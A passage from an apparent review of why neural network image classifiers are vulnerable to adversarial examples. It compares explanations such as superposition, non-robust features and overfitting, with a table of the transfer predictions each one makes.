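The evidence from image classifiers is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer to vision transformers and compared each attack's effect on uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the class directions. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

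In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to link superposition to non-robust features. In a reconstruction task with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. But the design makes this outcome likely. In the sparsest setting, the attack could change an input by roughly five times the size of an active weak feature. The task also has no classes, so "non-robust" here means only that a feature is weak.

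### What would tell these explanations apart?

The explanations lead to different expectations about transfer, and about what happens when only the data or only the network changes.

| Cause of vulnerability | Transfer between networks | New data, same architecture | Same data, different network or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of measure | Likely if the networks rarely disagree | Helps only if the images are less spread out | No help |
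| Tilt from overfitting | Weak between different training samples | More images help | Regularisation helps |
| Leftover starting weights | Weak between different random starts | Helps if the images vary in more directions | Smaller starting weights help |
| Non-robust features | Strong if the networks learn the same patterns | Removing fragile patterns helps | Little help if training still rewards only accuracy |
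| Implicit bias | Strong for any width or random start | Fewer clusters help | Different units or optimisers can help |
| Superposition | Strong if the networks arrange features alike | Fewer features help | Wider layers help |

The experiments with altered training sets favour the explanations based on learning, since changing only the images made the same architecture more robust or moved its boundary. Adversarial examples also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, which counts against overfitting and random starting weights as the whole explanation. But those two explanations would predict Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which did not transfer.

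Several causes can operate in the same network, because an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change. The shrunken images that Jetley and colleagues used weakened only the original attacks. An attack designed for the shrunken images was as effective as the original attacks had been, because it used the directions the network still needed.
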